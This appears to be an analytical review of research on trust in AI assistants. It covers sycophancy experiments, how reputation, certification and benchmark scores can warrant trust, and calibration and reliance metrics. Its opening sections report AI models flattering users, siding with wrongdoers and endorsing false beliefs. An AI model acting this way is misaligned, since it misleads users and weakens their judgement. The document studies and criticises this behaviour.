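
Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the facts. Cheng and colleagues studied a broad form of it, in which a model approves of what the user has done. In 2025 they gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. When the models took a clear position on statements describing problematic actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they approved of 47% of them. Newer models may have different rates.

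The researchers used both the imagined disputes and a live chat to test how such approval affects people. In the chat, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's conduct as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. The table compares people whose AI took their side with people whose AI did not.

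| Measure | Imagined dispute | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Belief in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Belief in the AI's good will | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Intention to use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Flattery raised both kinds of trust, but by less than half a point on the 0-to-7 scales in the live chat. Agreement changed people's view of their own conduct much more. Many participants did not recognise the flattery. According to the preprint, those who had talked to the flattering model called it objective or fair about as often as the others did theirs.

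The experiment with imagined disputes provides evidence for both halves of the case against sycophancy, because people put more trust in the reply that went against the Reddit readers' verdict. That verdict is a particular community's moral judgement, however, not a fact like the shape of the Earth. The live chat can't show that people trusted a worse judge, because each version of the model had its verdict before the conversation began and wasn't judging the conflict.

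Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in trust may therefore reflect dislike of replies that condemned the user rather than a liking for replies that approved. A reply such as "you had a point, but you should apologise" might have earned as much trust as the flattering ones.

For factual questions, the evidence has to come from separate studies. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models endorsed more false beliefs than the original models. Lu and Yin found in a speed-dating experiment that people relied more on a model that had agreed with them, even when it was no more accurate. Together, these results suggest that sycophancy can increase reliance on a model while making its answers worse. The case against sycophancy is stronger than the case against warmth, for which an effect on trust has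 not been shown.

Sycophancy also makes an assistant's agreement more frequent and weaker as evidence that the user is right. Suppose a user is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and an independent assistant is right on 90% of them, whether or not she is right. They will agree on 66 questions, and she will be right on 63 of those, or 95%, so she has good reason to be more confident when it agrees. If the assistant instead switches to her answer on half of the questions where it would have disagreed, they will agree on 83, and she will be right on only 80% of those. If it always agrees, she will be right on 70%, the same as before she asked.

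A user can't tell from one reply whether an assistant honestly agrees with her or is flattering her, since the two may read the same. She would learn more by asking the question twice, in separate conversations, and stating opposite opinions. If the assistant agrees both times, it is responding to her opinion rather than to the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues did something close to this when they added false beliefs to their questions. Few people have a reason to try this test when the first reply has pleased them, and developers who train models on users' approval may make pleasing replies more common.

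### The case for warmth

Defenders of warm assistants can reply that accuracy on a fixed question is too narrow a measure, because a correct answer is of little use to a student who has given up or a patient who never mentioned his main symptom. A kind manner may encourage people to disclose what is wrong, persist with a difficult task, or take in an explanation they would otherwise resist.

The argument is plausible, but these experiments give it little direct support. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people are more willing to disclose certain topics to AI than to other people, but that research compares AI with people, not warm AI with cold AI. Neither they nor Ibrahim and colleagues set out to test whether warmth helps people persist or understand.

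Ibrahim and colleagues' design would also miss any benefit of disclosure, because they gave the warm and original models the same questions. In real use, people might tell a warm model more. If a patient tells a friendly assistant about chest pain that he would have kept from a curt one, the friendly assistant may give him a better answer. To offset the accuracy lost to warmth, fuller disclosure would have to prevent about 7 errors in every 100 answers, the average number that warmth added. But people who open up may also say that they are sad, and the warm models lost the most accuracy compared with the originals when users expressed sadness.

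Warmth might also make criticism easier to accept. In the preprint's experiment, a warm tone raised participants' belief in the AI's good will, and people may listen more readily to a critic who seems to be on their side. But tone made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were in the right or were willing to apologise, and the content of the reply mattered far more.

Warmth and honesty do not have to conflict. A good therapist can tell a client that he is wrong without seeming cold. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of this kind of disagreement, though they don't know whether it would preserve both qualities.

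## Is a good reputation a sound reason to trust a model?

Most people know an AI system's name before they know anything about its answers. They may have heard that its developer makes the best models, that it came top in a test, or that everyone at work uses it. Researchers disagree about whether such things can warrant trust.

Wischnewski and colleagues classify trust based on reputation as unwarranted and warn that a good reputation could make an unreliable system look reliable. But Jacovi and colleagues count expert opinion and test results as possible sources of warranted trust, and many reputations consist of such opinions and results, relayed through several people.

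### Which way the influence runs

For trust based on reputation, the causal definition of warranted trust requires the system's reliability to influence its reputation. Wischnewski and colleagues object that a reputation doesn't make a system more reliable, but the definition doesn't require that.

Suppose an accountant and a shopkeeper both trust the same tax assistant because of its good name. The accountant heard about it from her professional body, which tests every new version on tax questions and sends members the results within a week. The shopkeeper has admired the company since he saw pictures made with its image generator. If the company replaces the assistant's model with a worse one, the accountant will soon find out, but the shopkeeper's opinion won't change. Both rely on reputation, but only the accountant's trust is warranted.

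This suggests a condition that both sides could accept. A reputation warrants trust to the extent that the user would learn from it, soon enough to matter, if the system's reliability at her task changed. This condition excludes a name that would stay famous however much the product declined, the case that worries Wischnewski and colleagues. It also keeps the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed and applies it to trust that depends on other people.

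The qualifier "so far as" is needed because a change in a model's quality may not change how much users trust it. Suppose a model becomes much worse. There is an 80% chance that testers detect the decline, a 75% chance that they then publish it prominently, a 50% chance that a particular user sees the report, and a 50% chance that she trusts the model less as a result. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance that the decline lowers her trust. Even if each step had a 90% chance, the result would be only 66%.

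The size of a decline also affects whether users hear about it. Newspapers may report a spectacular failure within hours, while a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% may never make the news. A user who relies on a model's reputation is therefore better protected against a disaster than against a gradual decline.

A reputation based on regular testing can warrant more trust than a few months of casual use, because testers can check many more answers. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, a user who checks 20 answers could easily find anything from 13 to 19 of them correct. A tester who checks 1,000 will usually measure its accuracy to within 2.5 percentage points, and can therefore detect a modest decline that the user would almost certainly miss. However, the tester's questions may differ from the user's.

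### How a reputation reaches the user

Schlicker and colleagues describe how judgements about an AI system spread among the people and organisations involved with it. They distinguish primary cues, which come directly from the system, from secondary cues, which come from someone else's assessment of it. A developer who tests the system sees primary cues. A certification body may run its own tests, but it may also use the developer's figures, which are secondary cues. The body then issues a label, a manager buys the system partly because of the label, and an employee hears the manager praise it. Journalists also produce secondary cues when they turn a table of scores into a headline about the best model.

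Information can also travel from users back to developers. An employee's bug report, for example, may lower the developer's opinion of the system and lead to a repair. Schlicker and colleagues therefore describe a network rather than a one-way chain.

Secondary cues such as a good reputation save a great deal of work, because most people lack the expertise to evaluate a system's documentation. But each party judges the system by its own standards, and usually passes on its verdict without saying what those standards were.

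| Who assesses the system | What they may want from it | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stable performance; a better benchmark score than existing systems | Accuracy figures and documentation |
| Certification body | Compliance with agreed criteria | A report or label |
| Employer or vendor | Higher profits, lower costs and risks | A speech by the chief executive; an advertising campaign |
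| Other users | Help with their own tasks | Reviews and recommendations |

An employee who hears the chief executive recommend a system may assume it is accurate, when the executive meant that it saves money. Certification has the same problem on a larger scale, because criteria differ between places. Schlicker and colleagues point out that a system could count as trustworthy in the United States but not in the European Union.

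### Where the chain breaks

Some parties do lie. Schlicker and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars contained software that recognised official tests and reduced emissions during them. The cars passed real tests, but the results were weak evidence of how they behaved on the road.

Honest summaries can also mislead. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a developer who gives a certification body a system's accuracy but not its recall, the share of real cases the system finds. Suppose a program classifies 1,000 heartbeat recordings, 50 of them abnormal. If it labels every recording normal, it is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero. A certification body that receives only the accuracy figure could approve a program that never detects a heart problem.

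Test results also go out of date. A test measures one version of a system, but a product can keep the same name for years as the system changes. After the freelancer's tax assistant switched to a cheaper model in March, any review from February described a version no longer in use. Outdated results can also lead people to trust a product too little if it has improved since it got a bad reputation.

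A score may also come from a different task than the user's. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Commission alleged that the company had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify only academic writing, and that independent testing found it just 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Random guessing would be right about half the time. A customer who wanted to check blog posts would have learned almost nothing useful from the advertised figure.

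Finally, people copy one another. Suppose a new employee thinks an assistant is as likely to be good as bad, and five colleagues recommend it. If each colleague tested it separately and such tests are right 70% of the time, the chance that it is good rises to almost 99%. But if one colleague tested it and the other four repeated her opinion, the five recommendations provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is only 70%. The new employee may not be able to tell which happened. Copied opinions are also slow to change, because the four colleagues who never tested the assistant have no results of their own to reconsider.

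### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models. In one respect it is an excellent basis for a reputation, because a model's ability directly affects its score and testers can repeat the benchmark for each new version. Someone who looks up the latest score for the exact model she uses avoids many of the failures described above.

A benchmark score can rise without any improvement in the ability it is supposed to measure. Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems, and a model can solve 60% of those it has never seen. If it memorised the solutions to 100 of the problems during training, it will score 68%. A rival that has seen none of the problems and solves 65% of them will rank lower, even though it would be the better choice for new work.

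If a benchmark's answer key rejects correct solutions to 50 of its 500 problems, a model that solves every problem correctly would score 90%, while a model that had memorised the faulty key could score 100%. A score above 90% on that benchmark can therefore be a sign of memorisation.

A small lead may also be due to chance, even if neither model had seen the problems. On a test of 500 problems, the margin of error for the difference between two scores is about 6 points either way if we treat the results as independent, so a 3-point lead could easily be chance. Headlines about which model came first usually omit this margin, so users may see a clear ranking that the test did not establish.

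A user who trusts a model because of its score is therefore also trusting the benchmark. Few users have looked at the problems in any benchmark, so most need someone else's opinion of it, which is also a secondary cue.

### Brands and stated accuracy in experiments

In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues (2019) introduced 519 people online to a car that could drive itself under certain conditions. They described the system's reliability as low or high and its brand's reputation as below average, average or above average. Both reliability and reputation affected participants' trust. People who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, relied more on the reliability information than others did.

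Wischnewski and colleagues cite this study when they class reputation as a source of unwarranted trust. That is correct for the experiment, because the researchers chose the brand's reputation separately from the system's reliability, so reputation carried no information about reliability. In the car market, though, a company with a long record of reliable cars may well have a better reputation. The experiment shows that a brand can change trust when it is uninformative, but it can't show how informative brands usually are.

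Participants in this experiment were told about both cues. Once a user has her own experience with a model, it may matter more than what she is told. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach reported in 2019 that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and that what they observed could change the effect of the stated figure. Participants in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment soon disregarded false reliability information, which also suggests that experience matters more. In another study that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, a system's perceived expertise had no effect on trust when the system was inaccurate.

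These results are reassuring about false claims of accuracy only where people can see the model's errors. A programmer whose code won't run will soon discount an inflated accuracy figure. Someone who asks about medieval history may never learn that an answer was wrong, in which case the claim that persuaded her to use the assistant will keep its influence. Reputation therefore probably matters most when users have little chance of discovering that it is undeserved.

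A good reputation may also make people slower to accept that a system has got worse. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study by Pop and co-authors in which people with high expectations of automated systems adjusted their trust more appropriately than others when reliability rose, but not when it fell. The study measured expectations, not the effect of a brand, so applying it to reputation is an inference. If the inference is right, it is a problem for users of well-known products, who need to notice declines more than improvements.

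Keeping information about a system's reliability current seems to help. Wischnewski and colleagues report that updated information improved trust calibration more than a fixed display did. This fits the condition for warranted reputation, since a fixed figure doesn't show users when reliability has changed.

### What surveys of AI brands measure

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of six countries for its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). On average, 29% said they trusted ChatGPT, compared with 18% for Google's Gemini and 12% each for Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Most of the other brands scored below 10%.

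These figures partly measure fame. The Institute attributes most of the low scores to low awareness, because people can't say they trust a system they have never heard of. Awareness of ChatGPT ranged from 68% in Argentina to 79% in Denmark, which implies that 37% to 43% of the people who had heard of it trusted it. Awareness of Gemini was 59% in the United States and 36% in Denmark. If its six-country average lay between those figures, 31% to 50% of the people who had heard of it trusted it. ChatGPT's large lead may therefore shrink or disappear among people who have heard of both.

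A model can become famous for reasons that have little to do with its reliability. In Argentina, 63% of people knew of Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, but far fewer people in Europe did. The Institute suggests that the Chinese company DeepSeek owed its 20% recognition to press coverage of a model it released in January 2025. Appearing in a popular app or in the news doesn't make a model more accurate.

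More recent surveys show widespread trust among people who use AI for news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), a Portuguese article about the results, reports that 72% of those who use AI for news say they trust the answers they get. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports a much lower figure from the Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, in which 44% of active users trust AI-generated news. Differences in the question and in who counted as a user could explain much of the gap. Neither figure describes the public as a whole, because people who distrust AI are also less likely to use it for news.

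The Decoder reports that only 4% of users regularly click through to the original sources. Errors can hurt a reputation only if somebody finds them and tells others. When few users check, a brand's good name among them may mostly reflect speed and convenience, which they can judge without checking. People in the 2025 survey gave both as reasons for trusting AI-generated search answers.

### What a bad system could not afford to show

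Companies with poor models have as much reason to seek a good reputation as companies with good ones. In 2001, the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta described this kind of difficulty as a second problem of trust. Someone deciding whether to trust a person must look for signs of trustworthiness and then decide whether to trust those signs, because a dishonest person can imitate them.

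Signalling theory helps answer the second question. A sign is convincing if a trustworthy party can show it and an imitator either can't or would lose more than he gained by doing so. The maker of a bad model loses almost nothing by claiming it is accurate, so the claim alone is very weak evidence of accuracy.

Suppose a company earns $1 for each answer its assistant gives and promises to pay $10 for each wrong one. If the assistant is right 98% of the time, the promise costs an average of 20 cents per answer and the company keeps 80 cents. If it is right only 80% of the time, the promise costs an average of $2 per answer and the company loses $1. Only a company with a reliable assistant can afford to keep making this promise, so the promise is good evidence of reliability.

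The evidence is only as good as users' ability to detect errors. If users notice just one wrong answer in ten, the worse assistant's promise costs its maker 20 cents per answer, and the maker can profit by imitating the better assistant.

Liao and Sundar apply this theory to AI. They recommend that the industry favour "expensive" cues, which take real investment to make believable. Their examples include audit trails, thorough documentation, endorsements, certification by an established review board, and features that let users customise a system. They consider an accuracy figure less "expensive" than a well-designed visual explanation of how a model works.

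However, an expensive signal is a sound reason to trust a model only if it costs makers of bad models more than makers of good ones. A rich company can pay for excellent visual explanations and customisation features whether or not its model is accurate, just as it can pay for a polished interface. Liao and Sundar include this requirement in their account of the theory, which describes a signal as something that those with less of a quality could not afford. But their definition of an expensive cue counts any investment by the creator, including money that a bad model's maker could spend just as easily.

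On this view, an accuracy figure that is easy to publish can be better evidence than an expensive display if publishing a false figure carries a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission's order against Workado prohibited the company from making unsupported claims about its products' effectiveness. Enforcement of this kind makes false claims riskier with almost no effect on true ones, but it works only if someone tests the product and reports the result.

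### Certification

Certification can be a sound reason to trust a model, because a bad model is more likely to fail the test than a good one. Suppose half of all tax assistants are good. A good one has a 90% chance of passing a certification test, and a bad one has a 20% chance. An assistant that passes on its only attempt then has an 82% chance of being good.

Now suppose developers can take the test up to five times and publish only a pass. If each attempt is independent, nearly every good assistant will eventually pass, but so will 67% of the bad ones. The chance that a certified assistant is good falls to 60%. To judge the label, a user would need to know how many attempts the developer made. The same reasoning applies when a developer tries many benchmarks and advertises the one on which its model did best.

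A certificate's reliability also depends on the certifier's incentives. Jacovi and colleagues note that an expert who examines a model may not be exposed to its decisions, and so may lose nothing if it later fails the people who relied on it. If the developer pays the fee, the certifier may even gain by being lenient. A certifier that would lose business after approving a bad model has a stronger reason to be careful, but someone must again discover and publicise the failure.

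Users may simply follow the certifier's opinion without looking into any of this. Doing so works well if the certifier tests the current version on a relevant task and withdraws its mark when the model gets worse. But a user who sees only the mark will trust the model just as much if the certifier does none of these things.

Liao and Sundar worry that expensive cues could push out small companies. A small developer with an excellent model may be unable to pay for certification, and users who have learned to expect a certificate will then trust the model too little. The signalling argument suggests that certifiers could partly solve this by charging small developers less while keeping the test just as difficult. The certificate would be no easier for a bad model to earn, because the test is what keeps bad models out, and a high fee excludes companies with little money.

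## Can trust be right on average and still do harm?

A user acts on one answer at a time, so her trust can be right on average but wrong for every answer she acts on. Suppose an assistant gives 300 answers, and 80% are right. It words 200 confidently and hedges the other 100, but its tone is unrelated to accuracy, so 80% of each group are right. The user puts 95% trust in the confident answers and 50% in the hedged ones. Her average trust is 80%, which matches the assistant's reliability, but she over-trusts the confident answers by 15 points and under-trusts the hedged ones by 30.

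### Splitting the error into parts

Mean squared error is a common way to score estimates like hers. Each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, her trust in it is subtracted, and the difference is squared. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A right answer that she trusted at 95% adds 0.0025 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. By following the assistant's tone, she scores 0.205 over all 300 answers, which is worse than the 0.160 scored by someone who puts 80% trust in every answer.

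A formula that meteorologists use to grade weather forecasts shows where her error comes from:

mean squared error = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error compares her trust with the share of right answers at each level of trust she uses. The gaps here are 15 and 30 points, and the average of their squares is 0.045.
- Resolution measures how far accuracy in each of those groups differs from overall accuracy. It is zero here because both groups are 80% right.
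- Uncertainty is the overall share of right answers multiplied by the share of wrong ones, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160. It is the same for everyone who uses this assistant.

This calibration test is stricter than comparing two averages because errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. The next table keeps the user's trust at 95% and 50% but changes how tone relates to accuracy. Average trust and average accuracy are both 80% in every row.

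| Trust | Accuracy of confident / hedged answers | Calibration error | Resolution | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 50% | 95% / 50% | 0 | 0.045 | 0.115 |
| 80% for all | 80% / 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 95% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 0.045 | 0 | 0.205 |
| 95% / 50% | 72.5% / 95% | 0.101 | 0.011 | 0.250 |

In the last row, the hedged answers are better. The user would have done equally well by putting 50% trust in every answer, which also gives an error of 0.250.

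### From wrong trust to wrong decisions

A squared error harms the user only when it leads her to do something she would not have done with accurate trust. Whether it does depends on the stakes. Suppose, for example, that she gains $10 by acting on a right answer and loses $90 by acting on a wrong one. She should act only if her trust is above 90%, because only then does her expected gain exceed her expected loss.

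| Cost of acting on a wrong answer | Trust needed | Answers the tone-follower acts on | Her result | Result with 80% trust in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 33% | All 300 | +$2,100 | +$2,100 |
| $15 | 60% | 200 confident ones | +$1,000 | +$1,500 |
| $90 | 90% | 200 confident ones | −$2,000 | $0 |
| $290 | 97% | None | $0 | $0 |

She loses money by ignoring good advice that sounds hesitant when errors are fairly cheap, and by acting on confident answers she should have checked when errors are expensive. In both cases her trust is the same, and exactly right on average. When errors are extremely cheap or extremely expensive, her uneven trust does no harm, because both her levels of trust lead to the same decision as 80% would.

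### Accepting the right number of answers

Researchers often record how many answers people accept, which can hide the same problem. Suppose a user accepts 80 answers out of 100 from an assistant that is right 80% of the time. If she chooses them by an irrelevant cue, she will typically accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and reject 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. She makes 32 mistakes, compared with the 20 she would have made by accepting everything, so she does worse if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Yet her acceptance rate matches the assistant's accuracy, and it would be the same if she had accepted only the 80 right answers and made no mistakes.

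How often someone should accept answers from a system that is 80% accurate depends on how accurate she is without it. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* compares the chance that the AI succeeds at a task, the user's estimate of that chance, and the chance that she succeeds by doing the task herself. Suppose she has 100 questions and would get 60% right on her own. She should accept every AI answer, which would get her 80 right. If she matched her acceptance rate to the AI's accuracy, choosing 80 answers by a tone unrelated to whether they were correct and answering the other 20 herself, she would get only 76 right. If she would get 90% right on her own, she should accept none of the AI's answers.

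A user with a useful cue, such as the subject of a question, can do better by accepting some answers than by accepting all or none. The assistant introduced earlier was right on 48 of 50 history questions and 32 of 50 tax questions. A user who can answer 38 of 50 correctly in either subject should accept all its history answers and answer the tax questions herself, which gives her 86 right answers out of 100. Her best acceptance rate is therefore 50%, even though the assistant is right 80% of the time.

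### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to separate following an AI system too often from following it in the wrong cases. They begin by counting only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree, because when they agree nobody can tell which of them the person followed. They then compare four payoffs:

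- The baseline is what the person would earn by always following the AI or always following herself, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is what a perfectly rational person would earn by choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the information available.
- The constrained benchmark is what that rational person would earn if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
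- Actual performance is what the real person earned.

Combining the two judgements could add at most the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which Guo and colleagues use as their unit of measurement.

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual performance) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The assistant is right on 40 of the 50 history questions and 20 of the 50 tax questions. Always following the assistant gives 60 right answers, which is the baseline. Following it only on history, and keeping the user's own answers on tax, gives 70, which is the benchmark.

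| What the user does | Share of cases in which she follows the AI | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it on history only | 50% | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it on history and on 20 tax questions | 70% | 66 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Follows it on half of each, going by an irrelevant tone | 50% | 50 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Follows it on 70% of each, going by an irrelevant tone | 70% | 54 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

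The user in the third row relies on the assistant exactly as often as she should and gets the worst result in the table. Her discrimination loss of 2.0 means she lost twice as much as good judgement could have added. The user in the second row over-relies by 20 points but gets 16 more answers right.

The last two rows also show that correcting over-reliance can make results worse. If the user in the last row learned to follow the AI only 50% of the time but still went by tone, she would get 4 fewer answers right. The "appropriate" rate only helps users who can tell which answers to follow, and the best policy here for anyone else is to follow the AI every time.

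### What three experiments looked like on a second reading

Guo and colleagues applied this method to data from three published experiments. In the most informative, Bansal and co-authors (2021) gave people questions from the entrance test for American law schools. Participants saw an AI's answer, and some groups also saw explanations. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each might correct the other's mistakes.

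Participants working with the AI did better than either would have done alone. Explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and co-authors suggested that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants had over-relied in every group, but relying too often caused very little of the total loss. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers to the wrong questions, and participants captured only a small part of what they could have gained by choosing better which answers to accept. Lowering their trust in all of the AI's answers would therefore have recovered little of the loss.

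The second experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by ever overruling it. Participants who learned the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap of the words that had influenced it, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure gave people information about how the AI's predictions relate to the truth. The result is slightly puzzling because one overall figure can't show which reviews the AI has misjudged. The figure may have helped people judge when their own opinion was the weaker one.

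In the third, Fogliato and co-authors (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, and others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in performance. On the new measures, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI.

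These results probably overstate the benefit of better cues. In most of the analyses, each case was nearly unique, so the calculation in effect let the rational person know how every case would turn out. There may be no real cue that could have told participants which law-school questions the AI would get wrong. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which removes much of this advantage, and their conclusions held. The method also divides by the gain available from combining the two judgements, so the gaps look large when that gain is small, as in the hotel study.

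Discrimination loss also doesn't identify its cause, because a participant may misjudge either the AI or herself. So the reanalysis shows that people often trust the AI in the wrong cases, but not that a misleading tone or explanation caused this.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a model in which accuracy depends separately on how well people tell right advice from wrong and how ready they are to take any advice. When the human and the AI are equally accurate, people do best with no leaning towards or away from advice, and they improve further as they get better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people follow AI advice more but did not help them separate correct advice from incorrect. It also cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance, but showing explanations with the AI's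 predictions worked no better than showing the predictions alone.

### Averages across people and systems

An average over many users can hide opposite mistakes. Suppose 50 novices put 95% trust in an assistant, 50 experts put 65% trust in it, and it is right 80% of the time for both groups. Average trust is 80%, which matches the assistant's accuracy. But the novices will act on its answers in tasks that require 90% certainty, and the experts will ignore it in tasks where 70% would be enough.

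There is little evidence that real novices and experts differ in this way. Wischnewski and colleagues mention one study in which experts were generally less willing than lay users to rely on automation. That reluctance may be warranted, because an expert who is right 90% of the time has good reason to overrule an assistant that is right 80% of the time. This research also includes few experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them tested novices. People's opinion of their own ability may matter as much as the ability itself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who overestimated themselves relied on AI too little.

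There is better evidence that people make opposite mistakes about different systems. In an experiment by Jensen and co-authors on spotting dangerous vehicles, one group delegated too many images to an unreliable aid, and another delegated too few to a reliable one. A company that averaged the two groups might have found almost nothing wrong, even though the first group was leaving images to a system that handled them poorly and the second was doing work that a good system could have done better.

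### Averages across kinds of answer

A single system can also be far more reliable for one kind of answer than for another. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a breast-cancer screening test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of women without cancer. Of 1,000 women screened, about 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. But 99 of the other 990 also test positive, so only about 7% of positive results are correct.

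The test gives the right result for 899 of the 1,000 women, or 90%. Someone who put 90% trust in every result would be right on average, but too cautious about negative results, which are almost always correct, and far too confident in positive ones. Physicians sometimes make a similar mistake because they confuse the share of cancers that the test detects with the share of positive results that are correct.

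An AI system with unbalanced training data can produce the same pattern. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, both before and after seeing an AI's advice. One version of the AI had learned from balanced data. The other had learned from data with too many dengue cases, so it tended to suggest dengue too often. The unbalanced version made it harder for people to rely on the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong, while balanced data helped them do so over time. The experiment was small and used artificial patients, but it illustrates how a system's pattern of errors can make its advice harder to judge.

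### Averages across stakes

The same number of mistakes can cost very different amounts. Suppose a user gets 100 answers, 20% of which are wrong. A mistake costs $100 on 10 of the questions and $1 on the other 90. Checking an answer always reveals whether it is wrong, but she has time to check only ten, so she accepts 90 unchecked whichever ten she picks. If she checks the ten expensive ones, the errors she misses will cost her about $18. If she checks the ten that sound most hesitant, and tone is unrelated to stakes or accuracy, she will typically check one expensive answer and nine cheap ones, and the errors she misses will cost about $196.

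*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes a measure that takes such differences into account. It weights false alarms and missed cases separately, and adds a penalty for the time people spend resolving conflicts between the AI's advice and their own opinion. The AI's value is the loss people would have suffered alone minus the loss they suffer with its help. An assistant that slightly reduces the number of mistakes can have a negative value if it replaces minor mistakes with serious ones, or if it often interrupts people who were right.

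It is unclear whether users lower their trust when more is at stake. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study in which people found a system less trustworthy when its failures would have worse consequences, but another study found that the stakes had no effect. Even if people become more cautious about serious questions, they still have to recognise which ones are serious, and an AI can give a wrong drug dose in the same calm tone as a wrong film date.

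### How a study can miss the harm

Suppose a user tries four assistants that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Her average trust in each matches its reliability exactly, but she trusts each assistant's confident answers far too much and its hedged ones far too little, because tone is unrelated to whether an answer is right. She could still score perfectly on every measure that Wischnewski and colleagues found in their survey.

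The most common kind of measure is relative. It tests whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one, and she does. Correlational measures test whether trust rises and falls with reliability, and her correlation across the four assistants is 1, the highest possible. Merritt and co-authors, who used a measure like this, warned that a person whose trust changes dramatically may be overreacting to changes in reliability.

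The remaining kind is behavioural and compares what people do with what they ideally should do. It comes closest to measuring harm, and 18 papers in the survey used some version of it. But if the ideal is only a number of tasks to delegate, as in the experiment with vehicle images, someone can delegate the right number but choose the wrong tasks. People may also delegate more just because they want less work.

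Questionnaires also have limits. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* had no data on the system's performance, so it measured calibration by asking users whether their trust matched what the system could do. A user who follows tone and believes that tone is informative would answer yes. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used trust questionnaire with 1,485 people. They found that its 12 items measure trust and distrust as two separate things, although researchers often combine them in one score. Suppose someone answers 6 out of 7 on every item. After the usual reversal of the five distrust items, her combined score is 4.3, close to the 4.0 of someone who answers 4 throughout. Yet the first person may have strong reasons both to use the system and to fear it, while the second may have no opinion.

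### Measuring reliance case by case

A study can avoid many of these problems by recording each person's answer before and after the AI's advice. Von Felten and colleagues use two measures that Schemmer and co-authors developed for this purpose. Relative AI reliance is the percentage of cases in which a person switched to the AI's answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the percentage in which she kept her first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always made the right choice would score 100% on both.

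Neither the AI-reliance score nor the self-reliance score is very useful alone. A person who follows every piece of advice scores 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance. One who follows 80% of it because of an irrelevant cue scores 80% and 20%. The two scores add up to 100% whenever a person's choices have nothing to do with who is right. A total clearly above 100% is evidence that she can tell who is right, and a total below 100% suggests that her cue is misleading her.

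Even these measures share a flaw that Guo and colleagues find in any definition that judges reliance by how the case turned out. If an assistant is right 95% of the time on some kind of question and a user is right 50% of the time, she should follow it every time. When it is wrong and she was right, following it will lower her self-reliance score, even though her decision was sensible. A simple count also treats a case where the user and the AI were about equally likely to be right the same as one where either was much more likely to be right.

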